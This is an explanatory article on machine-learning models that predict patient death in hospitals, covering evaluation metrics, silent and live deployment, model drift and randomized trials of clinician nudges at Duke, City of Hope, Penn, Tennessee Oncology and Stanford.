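# Lessons from hospital models that predict patient death

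## What these models predict and how hospitals test them

A mortality-prediction model estimates a patient's chance of dying within a stated time, from the next few hours to the next few years. Hospitals run these models on the electronic health record, which holds a patient's diagnoses, test results and treatments. When the estimate passes a level the hospital has chosen, the software flags the patient to a member of staff. Deterioration models work the same way, but predict either death or a sudden worsening, such as a transfer to intensive care, during the current hospital stay.

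Suppose a 74-year-old woman with cancer is admitted to hospital with pneumonia, and the model flags her the next morning. Staff could try to prevent her death, for instance by calling the rapid response team, which comes to the ward when a patient is getting dangerously worse. They could prepare for it by asking what she understands about her illness and what treatment she would want if it progressed. Clinicians call this advance care planning, and the serious illness conversation is one structured form of it. Or the hospital could use the score to help ration a scarce treatment, such as a transplant, between her and other patients.

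If the flag is wrong and the patient was never in much danger, a visit from the rapid response team takes up staff time, and repeated needless visits make staff somewhat less willing to hurry. A needless conversation about dying may upset her, though it may also help, since people with cancer can benefit from recording their wishes long before the end of life. It would be worse if doctors who saw the flag treated her less aggressively. If the hospital withholds treatment because of the score, she may die as a result, and the self-fulfilling prediction will be recorded as correct.

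The harm from missing a dying patient also depends on what the prediction is for. If the hospital is trying to rescue patients, someone it could have saved may die. If it is trying to prepare them for death, she may spend her last days in intensive care because nobody asked whether she wanted to. When treatment is rationed, some schemes favour the patients most likely to die without it and others favour those most likely to survive with it, so a patient whose risk is underestimated may miss out on treatment or get it at another patient's expense.

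A model that is safe for one of these purposes can therefore be dangerous for another. Duke University Health System in North Carolina built a model to predict, from data available at admission, which adults would die in hospital. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) describe a one-page fact sheet for clinicians, laid out like an over-the-counter drug label, in which they warn against using the score to limit care or to choose who goes to intensive care. They point to a 2015 study in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because the hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used that model's estimates to assign intensive care beds would have taken them from the people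 who most needed them. Such an estimate describes the risk under usual care, so it stops being valid if the hospital uses it to take that care away.

### From intensive care scores to machine learning

The first widely used scores came from intensive care. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) traces them to APACHE, which a US group published in 1981 based on only 805 admissions, and SAPS, published in 1984 based on 679 patients in French units. APACHE II, the version that spread internationally, gives points for the worst readings of 12 physiological measures in the first 24 hours, plus points for age and chronic illness. A patient who has not had surgery and scores 20 to 24 points has roughly a 40% risk of death.

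Most such scores rest on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs:

ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Each X is a fact about the patient, such as age or blood acidity, and each β is a weight that statisticians fit to past cases. Raising X₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of death by e^β₁.

Much of the demand for these scores came from people who wanted to compare intensive care units fairly. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* (Keegan and Soares, 2016) explains the method, which divides the deaths in a unit by the number the score predicted for its patients. A ratio well above 1 suggests poor care. This comparison can be useful even when the score is often wrong about individuals. If the score is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 90% will live, but a doctor cannot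 tell whether her patient will be one of them. Doctors nonetheless came to use some scores for decisions about individual patients. One is MELD, a liver disease score that helps to allocate transplants.

Tree-based machine learning methods replace the single weighted sum of a plain regression with hundreds of small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits, which lets them pick up thresholds and combinations that the regression misses. NYU Langone Health in New York compared the approaches on its own admissions, using them to predict death or the start of hospice care within 60 days. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who lived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.79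 for a regression and 0.87 for a random forest, a tree-based model that used 9,614 inputs.

That gap does not always appear. Keegan and Soares list an AUC of 0.88 for APACHE IV, a later version that still uses regression, and Brajer and colleagues cite a regression on routine blood tests that reached 0.87. The patients differ from study to study, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they make it hard to argue that accuracy was the main gain. The practical gain was probably larger, because software that reads the record by itself can score every adult who comes to the hospital, including those nobody was worried about, without a nurse having to add up the points.

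### Measuring a model on 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 admitted patients, 30 will die. The model flags 97 patients, of whom 15 die and 82 survive. Its sensitivity, the share of deaths it flagged, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die, is 15 out of 97, or about 15%. Its false-positive rate, the share of survivors it flagged, is 82 out of 970, or about 8.5%.

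Calculating AUC doesn't require flagging any patients. Pairing each of the 30 patients who died with each of the 970 who lived gives 29,100 pairs. An AUC of 0.86 means that the patient who died had the higher score in about 25,000 of them.

A model is well calibrated if its risk estimates match how often patients die. If it gives 50 patients a 20% risk, about 10 of them should die. Halving every estimate would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated but leave its AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. A team needs only the ranking to list the ten sickest people on a ward, but a doctor who wants to tell a patient her chances also needs good calibration.

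The hospital flags patients who score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Brajer and colleagues used records from 2014 and 2015 to calculate how Duke's model would have performed at several thresholds, assuming 100 admissions a day.

| Threshold (predicted risk) | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flags per day | Correct flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 8% | 23.3 | 1.8 |
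| 4% | 61% | 12% | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 8% | 50% | 21% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 26% | 41% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The best row depends on what staff do when a patient is flagged. Twenty-three extra checks of pulse and blood pressure may be worthwhile to find 1.8 deaths. Twenty-three conversations about dying would be hard to justify by the score alone, because 21 or 22 of them would be with people who will leave hospital alive. Clinicians at NYU were very cautious and required a positive predictive value of 75%. In past records, that threshold identified only 4.6% of the deaths. When the model ran on new admissions for nine months, 50 of 77 well-timed flags (65%) were correct.

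Positive predictive value also depends on how common death is. If p is the death rate, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

If the death rate among the same 1,000 patients halves, 15 die. With sensitivity still at 50% and the false-positive rate at 8.5%, the model flags seven or eight of the patients who die and about 84 who survive, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The model has not changed, and its AUC may not change either, because AUC compares one patient who died with one who lived, regardless of how many there are of each. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would not notice that its staff are now responding to about twice as many false alarms for every true one.

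### The stages of testing

Testing tends to start with past records, then move to later records, another hospital, a silent period in which clinicians don't see the model's output, and live use. A few models also go through a trial of whether patients do better. Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones cannot. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a review of medical prediction generally, tests on outside records check whether a model works for new patients and in new places, silent running checks whether its inputs arrive reliably in real time, and only a study in which clinicians see the output can show whether they act differently.

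Duke's developers built their model on a random three quarters of 43,180 hospitalizations from October 2014 to December 2015, tested it on the rest and got an AUC of 0.87. A random split is an easy test because the held-out patients came to the same hospital in the same months and had their blood tested by the same laboratory. City of Hope, a cancer centre in Southern California, split its records by date instead, so its model was tested on later records than those it was built on. Rossi, Roberts and Zachariah, in *Prospective Evaluation of a 90-day Mortality Prediction Model*, report an AUC of 0.82 for death within 90 days. They had left out visits in the last week of life and any surviving patient without a visit at least a year later. There were good reasons for these exclusions, but they made the test patients unlike the patients the model would be used on. Five per cent of the test cases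 ended in death within 90 days, compared with nearly 10% once the model ran on everyone.

Duke also tested its model on 16,122 later hospitalizations at the same hospital, from 2018, and the AUC fell to 0.85. At two community hospitals in the same period, it was 0.89 and 0.84. These results are encouraging, but both community hospitals belong to Duke's health system and are 4 and 30 miles from the main site, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform in another state. NYU had a harder test within its own hospital system, because its Brooklyn hospital joined the shared record system late and supplied under 10% of the admissions used to build the model but 38% of those used to test it. The AUC was 0.84 in Brooklyn and 0.89 elsewhere.

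#### The silent period

During a silent period, the model runs on live data, but the people treating patients don't see its output. Duke's silent period lasted from February to April 2019 and covered 5,273 hospitalizations, bringing the study's total to 75,247. The AUC was 0.86, almost as high as on the older records. However, deaths had fallen from 3.0% of hospitalizations in the original data to 1.6%, and at a sensitivity of 60%, the positive predictive value fell from 12% to 8.5%.

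During the silent period, the team also found problems that testing on archived data would not have revealed. Names of data fields had changed since 2014, and the team had to map old names to new ones by hand. Because the record system uploaded its data overnight, the model ran at five in the morning, and a patient's score appeared between 5 and 29 hours after admission. That delay hardly matters for a conversation planned for the next day, but it would make the model unsuitable for rescuing a patient who worsens in the first few hours.

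City of Hope ran its model silently throughout 2020 on 28,567 patients, with an AUC of 0.86. The hospital's blood specialists suspected that the model did worse on people who had just had a bone marrow transplant. The pilot confirmed this, and City of Hope excluded those patients from some of its alerts. The model also drifted that year. Drift is a change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy after its developers have built it. The mix of patients shifted when the pandemic led the hospital to postpone visits or move them online. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUC across all patients fell in late spring 2020 and recovered over the summer. Drift is often slower than this and does not always reverse. Keegan and Soares describe the same loss of accuracy in intensive care scores as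 treatment and patients change.

Each hospital decides how long a silent period should last and what it should measure. Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues screened 891 articles for *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* and found 75 that described silent evaluations of medical AI. Nearly all of these reported AUC and similar figures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was happening to patients on the ward. The university noted in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that no formal guidelines for such tests exist.

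#### Live use

City of Hope connected its model to the live record in February 2021. Over the next seven and a half months the model performed well, with an AUC of 0.85, but the first alert built on it did less well. The alert prompted clinical social workers to help hospital patients complete an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes for care. Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah explain in *Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows* that the hospital had chosen a threshold at which it expected about half of the flagged patients to die within 90 days. In live use, 38% did. The death rate had been 15% in the silent pilot and was 9.8% afterwards. If the sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, the formula above shows that this fall would reduce the expected 50% to 38%. Roberts and colleagues call the lower death rate one factor among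 several, but this calculation suggests it could account for the whole shortfall.

The alert also performed differently from the model, because it appeared only when a social worker opened the patient's chart. Social workers opened about 61% of the charts that the model flagged, so sensitivity fell from 49% for the model to 34% for the alert. The alerts were correct 44% of the time, more often than the model's flags overall, because social workers were already opening the sickest patients' charts first. A silent period could not have measured either effect, since both came from how the staff worked.

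A second City of Hope alert popped up when doctors opened a chart and suggested ordering a consultation about the patient's goals. Doctors accepted the order but closed the chart without signing anything, which discarded the order. Somebody found the problem by comparing accepted orders with signed ones. The signed orders alone might have suggested that doctors had no use for the alert. The team moved the alert to the point where doctors sign orders, which helped modestly.

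Duke began using a later model from the same programme on its general medicine wards and then on a cancer ward. On the cancer ward, a quality-improvement specialist checked each flagged patient and emailed the attending physician, the nurse manager and others, encouraging the physician to hold an advance care planning conversation and record it with a template. In *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients*, Patel, Mara and colleagues (2024) compared 88 flagged patients from before the emails began with 77 from after. The share with a documented conversation rose from 2.3% to 80.5%. In *Quality Improvement Study Using a Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction Model Notification System*, Walter, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the adjusted share on the general medicine wards rose from 6.0% to 56.5%.

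What doctors wrote down changed a lot, but it is less clear how much changed for patients. On the cancer ward, Patel and colleagues found no significant difference in hospice referrals, intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths, although with groups this small they could have missed a moderate effect. Part of the rise in conversations also seems to have been a rise in paperwork. The share of flagged patients who switched during their stay from full resuscitation to a do-not-resuscitate order was 27% both before and after the emails began. Only 2% had a planning note before the emails, so doctors were presumably already talking to at least some of these patients and recording it somewhere else.

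#### A trial of whether patients do better

Before-and-after comparisons are also weak because other things change between the two periods. Duke's "before" patients on the cancer ward came in 2019 and its "after" patients in 2020 and 2021, with a pandemic in between. Comparing patients who had a conversation to those who did not is no more reliable. On general medicine, Walter and colleagues found that patients with a documented conversation went to hospice more often (22.2% against 12.6%) and stayed in hospital longer. They adjusted for the differences they could measure, but doctors choose whom to talk to, and they may well choose the patients they can see are dying.

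Random assignment deals with both problems. A hospital can randomize patients or doctors, or it can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups such as wards or clinics start using the model one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. During the rollout, some groups have the model and others do not, so researchers can separate its effect from other changes over the same period. The design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce a model everywhere, because it only has to stagger the start. City of Hope introduced its alerts across whole groups of clinicians and patients without random assignment, and Roberts and colleagues accept that they can draw few conclusions about cause and effect. *AI in Action*, a later conference abstract by Zachariah, reports more documented conversations and more billing for them, but gives no results for patients.

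Such trials take money and time, and a hospital that likes its model has little reason to run one that might show it doesn't help. Few medical AI devices of any kind have been tested on patient outcomes, according to a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues for treating a model like a drug, by deciding at the outset which patient outcome it should improve and then measuring that outcome. For a model meant to prompt conversations about dying, the outcome might be whether people received the care they had asked for, which AUC cannot measure and hospital records seldom contain.

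## University of Pennsylvania: prompting cancer doctors to talk about dying

In 2019 the University of Pennsylvania Health System (Penn) in Philadelphia ran one of the first randomized trials of live machine learning predictions in patient care. Penn's model, Conversation Connect, estimates the chance that a person with cancer will die within 180 days of a clinic visit. Penn uses the estimates to remind cancer doctors to hold serious illness conversations. In earlier studies, oncologists failed to identify more than half of their patients who had less than 6 to 12 months to live. Most people with cancer die without any record of a discussion about what they wanted.

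### The model and its silent run

*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model was developed using the records of 26,525 patients. The model uses gradient boosting, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Its 559 inputs include personal details, other illnesses and blood test results. They leave out the cancer's stage, its genetic variants and the patient's performance status, which is a doctor's rating of how well someone copes with daily life. An oncologist would normally want to know all of these, but only about a quarter of Penn's patients had a performance status coded in their records.

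Penn ran the model silently in March and April 2019 on 24,582 patients at 18 cancer practices. Of these patients, 4.2% died within 180 days. Physician's Weekly reported an AUC of 0.89, which is good for a model trained on records from 2016. The AUC varied by cancer type, from 0.96 for breast cancer to 0.74 for cancers of the nervous system. It was also higher for women (0.91) than for men (0.86), perhaps partly because the model did so well on breast cancer. The researchers found no significant difference by race or insurance.

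The researchers had chosen a threshold of 40% in advance. At that threshold, the model flagged 2.5% of patients, or about 615 people. Its positive predictive value was 45.2%, so about 278 of them died. Roughly 1,030 patients died in total, so the model's sensitivity was about 27%. In an editorial on the study, John Kang of the University of Washington and colleagues objected that the model missed most of the deaths and that around half the patients it flagged were still alive after 180 days. They suggested that clinicians might prefer to use it for cautious interventions, such as serious illness conversations.

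The model was well calibrated for patients with a predicted risk of 10% or less, but it overestimated the risk for patients above that. An oncologist who told a patient a high score would therefore often have been too pessimistic, but Penn mainly needed the scores to rank patients for a list.

### From Thursday's scores to a text message

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a weekly routine. Every Thursday morning, the software scored all patients who had an appointment the following week. Each clinician received an email showing how many serious illness conversations she had recorded in the past four weeks, with a message comparing her to her colleagues. The message differed for clinicians above eight conversations, those below eight, and the top ten performers.

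The email linked to a secure page that listed the clinician's highest-risk patients for the coming week, up to six, each with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The page described them as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation, and showed who had last held one with them and when. The clinician could tick a box to decline a reminder. Otherwise, she got a text message on the morning of the visit asking her to consider having the conversation, unless somebody had held one in the previous two months.

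Clinicians therefore received the text message by default and had to opt out to avoid it. They could still ignore it, and the patient would notice nothing unless the clinician raised the subject. A false alarm took only a moment of the clinician's attention, which makes a threshold as low as 10% easier to defend than in a system that acts on the flag by itself.

The limit of six names probably made the list more selective than the 10% threshold alone would have. A doctor with ten patients above 10% would see only the six at greatest risk. The median predicted risk was about 35% for listed patients in the 2019 trial, compared with 18% to 19% in a later Penn trial that enrolled patients at 10% or above without such a limit.

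### What the 2019 trial found

The stepped-wedge trial ran from June 17 to November 1, 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics. The researchers combined the two smallest clinics to make eight groups and kept them all on usual care for four weeks. They then introduced the new routine to two groups at a time, in random order, every four weeks. The university's review board waived the requirement for patients' consent because it considered the risk minimal. All the clinicians had already trained in a standard guide to serious illness conversations, so the trial tested whether reminders could get them to use a skill they already had.

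The share of high-risk patients' visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% (77 of 2,125) to 15.2% (304 of 1,999). Across all visits, it rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. Each group started at a randomly chosen time, so this is much better evidence than Duke's before-and-after comparisons.

As at Duke, the trial measured notes in the record. Manz and colleagues counted a conversation only if the clinician used a particular template, so clinicians could have merely switched templates. This is unlikely, because advance care planning notes written without the template stayed at just over 2% of high-risk visits in both periods. Some clinicians may still have been having these conversations all along and recording them in ordinary visit notes, which the trial did not count.

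About 85% of high-risk visits still had no recorded conversation. Manz and colleagues suggest several reasons, including lack of time, the short follow-up and patients the model had wrongly classed as high-risk. They had also excluded patients who already had a recorded planning conversation, which removed some of those whose doctors were most ready to talk.

#### Conversations with patients the model had not flagged

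Among patients who were not on the lists, the conversation rate rose by nearly two percentage points. The increase matters because these patients accounted for most of the visits. Subtracting the high-risk figures from the totals shows that more than half of the conversations under the new routine were with patients the model had not flagged (328, against 304 with flagged patients).

Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about the risk of death and began to notice other patients with a poor outlook. A simpler explanation is that the emails counted conversations with any patient, so a clinician who wanted to catch up with her colleagues could talk to any patient she was seeing. Both may have happened. If clinicians were mostly spotting dying patients whom the model had missed, the extra conversations made up for some of its low sensitivity, but if they were mostly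 trying to raise their counts, some of the conversations may have been poorly timed.

#### The model or the nudges?

The trial cannot show how much of the increase came from the predictions, because clinics received the list, the new email and the text messages together. To measure the model's own effect, Penn would have needed a group of clinicians who got the same emails and texts about patients chosen in a simpler way, such as everyone whose cancer had spread. If conversations had risen just as much in that group, the machine learning would have added little.

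For about a year before the trial, clinicians in every group had been getting weekly emails with their own conversation counts and an anonymous comparison with their peers. The emails continued until each group switched to the new routine. Even with this feedback, clinicians recorded conversations in only 3.6% of high-risk visits before the switch. The list and the texts were the main new elements, so they probably caused most of the increase in recorded conversations.

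A second Penn trial supports this, reported by Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*. It enrolled 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 10% between September 2021 and March 2022. By then the text reminders were routine at Penn, so every clinician in the trial received them. The researchers randomly assigned some clinical teams to also get weekly peer comparisons. Separately, they assigned some patients to get a short questionnaire before their visit, meant to prepare them for the conversation.

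| What was added to the text reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Peer comparison for clinicians | 11.5% |
| Questionnaire for patients | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Neither addition made a difference alone. Together they seemed to help, but the effect was about three more conversations per hundred patients and barely reached statistical significance (P = .049). Every group received reminders based on the model, so this trial also can't show how much the predictions themselves contribute.

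Of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire, 88% wanted "all the details" from their care team, and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. Many people who want to know their prognosis may therefore also want intensive treatment, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a good conversation will lead to less of it.

#### Which doctors responded

Results in the 2019 trial differed greatly between clinicians. In *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, Li, Manz and colleagues (2022) statistically sorted the trial's 42 oncologists into groups with similar practices. Among five specialists who saw few patients, the adjusted chance that a high-risk patient had a recorded planning conversation rose from 3.1% to 20.7%. Among nine oncologists with very busy practices, most of them generalists, it rose from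 1.9% to 10.7%. The other 28, specialists with fairly busy practices, looked after 70% of the high-risk patients, and among them it rose from 2.3% to only 7.6%.

Li and colleagues think time is a likely explanation, since the specialists with the fewest patients responded most. This fits poorly with their data on generalists, who saw about 50 patients a week, twice as many as the busy specialists, and still responded more. The group that improved most had only five oncologists and 139 patients, so a couple of enthusiasts could also have produced much of the difference.

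### What changed at the end of life

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the same clinics for 40 weeks, until April 2020, by which time the study included 20,506 patients. The effect lasted, with conversations taking place in 13.5% of high-risk visits under the new routine, compared with 3.4% before it. The odds of a conversation were 4.5 times as high before adjustment for clinic and period and 2.6 times as high after adjustment, so some of the increase probably reflects differences between clinics and a general rise over time.

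The increase was larger among patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their rate across all visits rose from 0.9% to 5.2%. Manz and colleagues suggest that the lists may have counteracted clinicians' biases about which patients to talk to.

They also examined the care of 1,188 patients who died, although hospice data were available for only 856 of them.

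| Outcome among patients who died | Usual care | New routine | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70–4.24) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
| Enrolment in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |
| Average days in hospice | 23.9 | 25.5 | 1.26 (0.67–2.37)* |

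*For days in hospice, the last column gives the adjusted effect on length of stay.

Only the use of cancer drugs near death changed significantly. Treatment that late seldom helps and can make the last days worse, so a real reduction would be welcome. But the estimate is fragile, partly because only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received such treatment. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, and the much larger effect, an odds ratio of 0.25, appears only after statistical adjustment. Among the patients the model had flagged, whom the routine was meant to help, the raw rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which was not a significant change.

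The longer follow-up also adds less randomized evidence than its size suggests, because every clinic was using the new routine by the fifth four-week period. From then on, the researchers had no clinics on usual care for comparison. The last weeks also overlapped with the start of the pandemic, when people had new reasons to stay out of hospital.

The study recorded 1,417 deaths, 622 of them (44%) among patients the model had not classed as high-risk. A better model might identify some of these patients, but probably not all. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* examined the model's scores for 3,280 Penn patients before they died and described a group whose predicted risk rose only very close to death. A weekly list can't give a doctor six months to prepare such a patient. Even under the new routine, only 31% of the patients who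 died had a recorded conversation, up from 19.5%.

The study did not ask patients or families whether the conversations had helped, or whether the care matched what the patient wanted.

### Fewer flags during the pandemic

In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2022), Parikh, Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's scores for 237,336 visits to Penn's cancer clinics in 2019 and 2020. They compared the months before March 2020 with June to December 2020, after stay-at-home orders had changed how people used the clinics.

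| Measure | Before the pandemic | June–December 2020 | When a hospital could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with no recent blood tests | 17.7% | 24.1% | At once |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% | At once |
| Visits flagged at the 10% threshold | 35.0% | 28.2% | At once |
| Sensitivity at the patient's first visit | 58.8% | 42.3% | After six months |

The patients' ages, other illnesses and blood test results (when they had any) were much the same in both periods. The main differences were that more visits took place by phone or video and fewer patients had had blood tests in the previous six months.

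The missing tests mattered because the model had learned to associate them with low risk. Before the pandemic, a cancer patient without a recent blood test was usually doing well. Visits without recent tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for visits with them in the later period. The scores without tests also barely varied, with the middle half between about 1.2% and 1.4%. A seriously ill patient who had avoided the laboratory for fear of infection would almost never reach the 10% threshold.

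A rough calculation suggests that missing tests explain only part of the drop. If the model had flagged nobody without recent tests and kept flagging patients with tests at the same rate as before, the share of visits flagged would have fallen from 35.0% to about 32.3%, a fall roughly 40% as large as the actual one. Scores also fell among patients who had tests, perhaps because they had fewer tests than before or because clinics were recording fewer diagnoses. Phone and video visits probably mattered less, since their average predicted risk (10.3%) was close to that of in-person visits (11.2%).

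#### Had the model got worse?

In this preprint, the first version of the study, Parikh and colleagues concluded that the model's performance had declined substantially. The version published in a medical informatics journal that November, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more measured. It reports a "substantial and sustained decline" in the identification of high-risk patients, but no marked decline in calibration or in the model's overall ability to rank patients.

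These findings are compatible because AUC can hold steady while many scores fall below a fixed threshold. Calibration is harder to explain, because lower scores should make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk. But Penn's model had been overestimating it. Before the pandemic, the average predicted risk was 13.2%, while the recorded death rate within six months was 7.4%. In the later period, the figures were 11.0% and 6.4%. Both fell by similar proportions, so the gap between prediction and outcome looked much the same. Parikh and colleagues note that they may have missed some deaths in the later period, in which case the model was doing worse than these figures suggest.

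The fall in sensitivity may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. They compared patients who appeared only before the pandemic with patients who appeared only in the later period. Most of the later group must have been new to the clinics, and new patients tend to have less in their records for a model to use. Sensitivity also fell, from 71.5% to 59.8%, when the researchers used a randomly chosen visit instead of the first, but this did not remove the difference between the groups.

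#### What a hospital would need to monitor

The AUC of City of Hope's model fell in the spring of 2020, so routine checks of AUC could have revealed the problem there. At Penn, such checks would have shown little, even after the six months needed to find out who had died. A weekly count of flagged visits would have shown the change almost immediately. Clinicians might not have noticed it, because nobody gets a reminder about a patient who has dropped off the list. Because lists were limited to six names, a busy doctor's list could also have stayed full while fewer patients exceeded the threshold.

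A falling count could mean that something has gone wrong or that patients are healthier, so a hospital has to look at the model's inputs to find the cause. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the drift study, told HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, that tracking measures such as the share of patients with missing laboratory results might reveal drift before it affects care. At Penn, this would have pointed to blood tests. The hospital could then have retrained the model or asked clinicians to review for themselves the patients without recent tests.

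### Making the referral automatic

Penn's reminders left oncologists with the hard part, which was finding time for the conversation and starting it. Parikh and others at Penn later worked with Tennessee Oncology, a large network of community cancer clinics, on a system that did more of the work for oncologists. It used a different kind of algorithm, a weighted count of risk factors drawn from national guidelines on palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports patients alongside their cancer treatment. The results therefore help show how to respond when an algorithm flags a patient, but provide little evidence about Penn's mortality model.

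In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 15 clinics to the new system or to usual care. The trial included 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or cancers of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. Each week the algorithm picked out patients with upcoming visits, and research staff checked their charts for errors. In the clinics with the new system, the oncologist then received a message explaining why the patient qualified for palliative care. Oncologists could opt out within 48 hours but had to give a reason. If they did not opt out, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

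Oncologists let the referral go ahead for 265 of 296 patients, and 166 of those patients accepted. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the intervention group saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% under usual care. Physicians in both groups had been receiving peer comparisons of their referral rates for two years before the trial began, so those comparisons cannot account for the difference. The effect may have been so much larger than at Penn because the default in Tennessee led to a phone call to the patient, while Penn's only determined whether a doctor got a text.

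The patients could also decline a visit, and more than a third of those the nurse was due to call did not agree to one. Penn's patients had no such say over the reminders. However, an automated score could now lead to a patient getting an unexpected call about palliative care.

Among patients who died, 6.5% in the new system (6 patients) had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% (14 patients) under usual care. The same outcome improved in Penn's 40-week study, so that earlier result is somewhat more likely to be real, but both counts here are small. Takvorian and colleagues found no significant effect on a broader measure of aggressive care near death, although their comparison group was already getting text reminders.

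Unlike the Penn trials, the Tennessee trial also asked patients about their quality of life and whether they felt heard and understood. Neither measure differed significantly between groups after 24 weeks, but only 78 patients completed a follow-up assessment at that point, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

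## Stanford: a home-built cancer model and Epic's End of Life Care Index

Stanford Health Care in California has also tried to reduce its oncologists' workload. It built a model to identify patients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread from where it began) who are likely to die within two years. Care coaches without medical degrees then handle most of the planning conversation with those patients. Stanford's record system also came with a ready-made score, the End of Life Care Index from the software company Epic, so researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

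### A model that draws on doctors' notes

Stanford has used its home-built model since 2020. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, 2025) reports that Stanford developed it on the records of 15,410 people with metastatic cancer, holding back a fifth of them for testing. Its 4,279 inputs include test results, vital signs, diagnosis and procedure codes, and phrases from doctors' notes and radiology reports. Notes can contain facts that Penn's model lacked, such as how far a cancer has spread, but some of the useful phrases are odd. For 806 of 1,399 patients, "total by" was among the five inputs that most lowered predicted survival. Doctors tend to write it when adding up the sizes of tumours, often for patients who have joined a clinical trial because standard treatment failed.

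Penn's model gives one number, the chance of death within 180 days. Stanford's divides the next five years into 12 intervals and estimates the chance that a patient who reaches the start of each one will survive it. Multiplying these gives the chance of surviving to any later point:

chance of surviving k intervals = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

If a patient's chances of surviving each of the first three intervals were 95%, 92% and 90%, her chance of surviving all three would be about 79%. This method makes better use of incomplete records than a model that predicts death within one year. If a patient moves away after eight months, the method can still use the intervals she completed, whereas the one-year model would have to exclude her or rely on a guess about whether she died.

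The model is a neural network, but its first layer combines all the inputs into a single weighted sum, so it is closer to an ordinary regression than the name suggests. Researchers can multiply each input by its weight to see what raised or lowered a patient's score. Doctors receive the predictions without this explanation. An earlier version predicted one-year mortality about as well as doctors did.

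### Care coaches and a randomized trial

Stanford first tried the model with coaches in two clinics, one for chest cancers and one for urological cancers. Every week, doctors and coaches received an email listing patients with upcoming visits who had a predicted survival of under two years and no recorded prognosis. A coach contacted each patient and discussed everything except the prognosis, which the doctor was supposed to discuss and record. Two other clinics, for skin cancers and sarcomas, continued without the emails or coaches.

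*Use of Machine Learning and Lay Care Coaches to Increase Advance Care Planning Conversations* (2022) reports that the share of patients with a documented planning conversation rose from 3% to 35% in the clinics with coaches and stayed at 3% in the others. The rate at which doctors recorded a prognosis also rose, from 2% to 27%. Clinicians in all four clinics had taken the same course in serious illness conversations, so the course alone seems to have changed little. But Stanford did not choose the clinics at random, and lung cancer doctors may differ from skin cancer doctors in how readily they discuss death. The intensity of care near the end of life was similar in both pairs of clinics.

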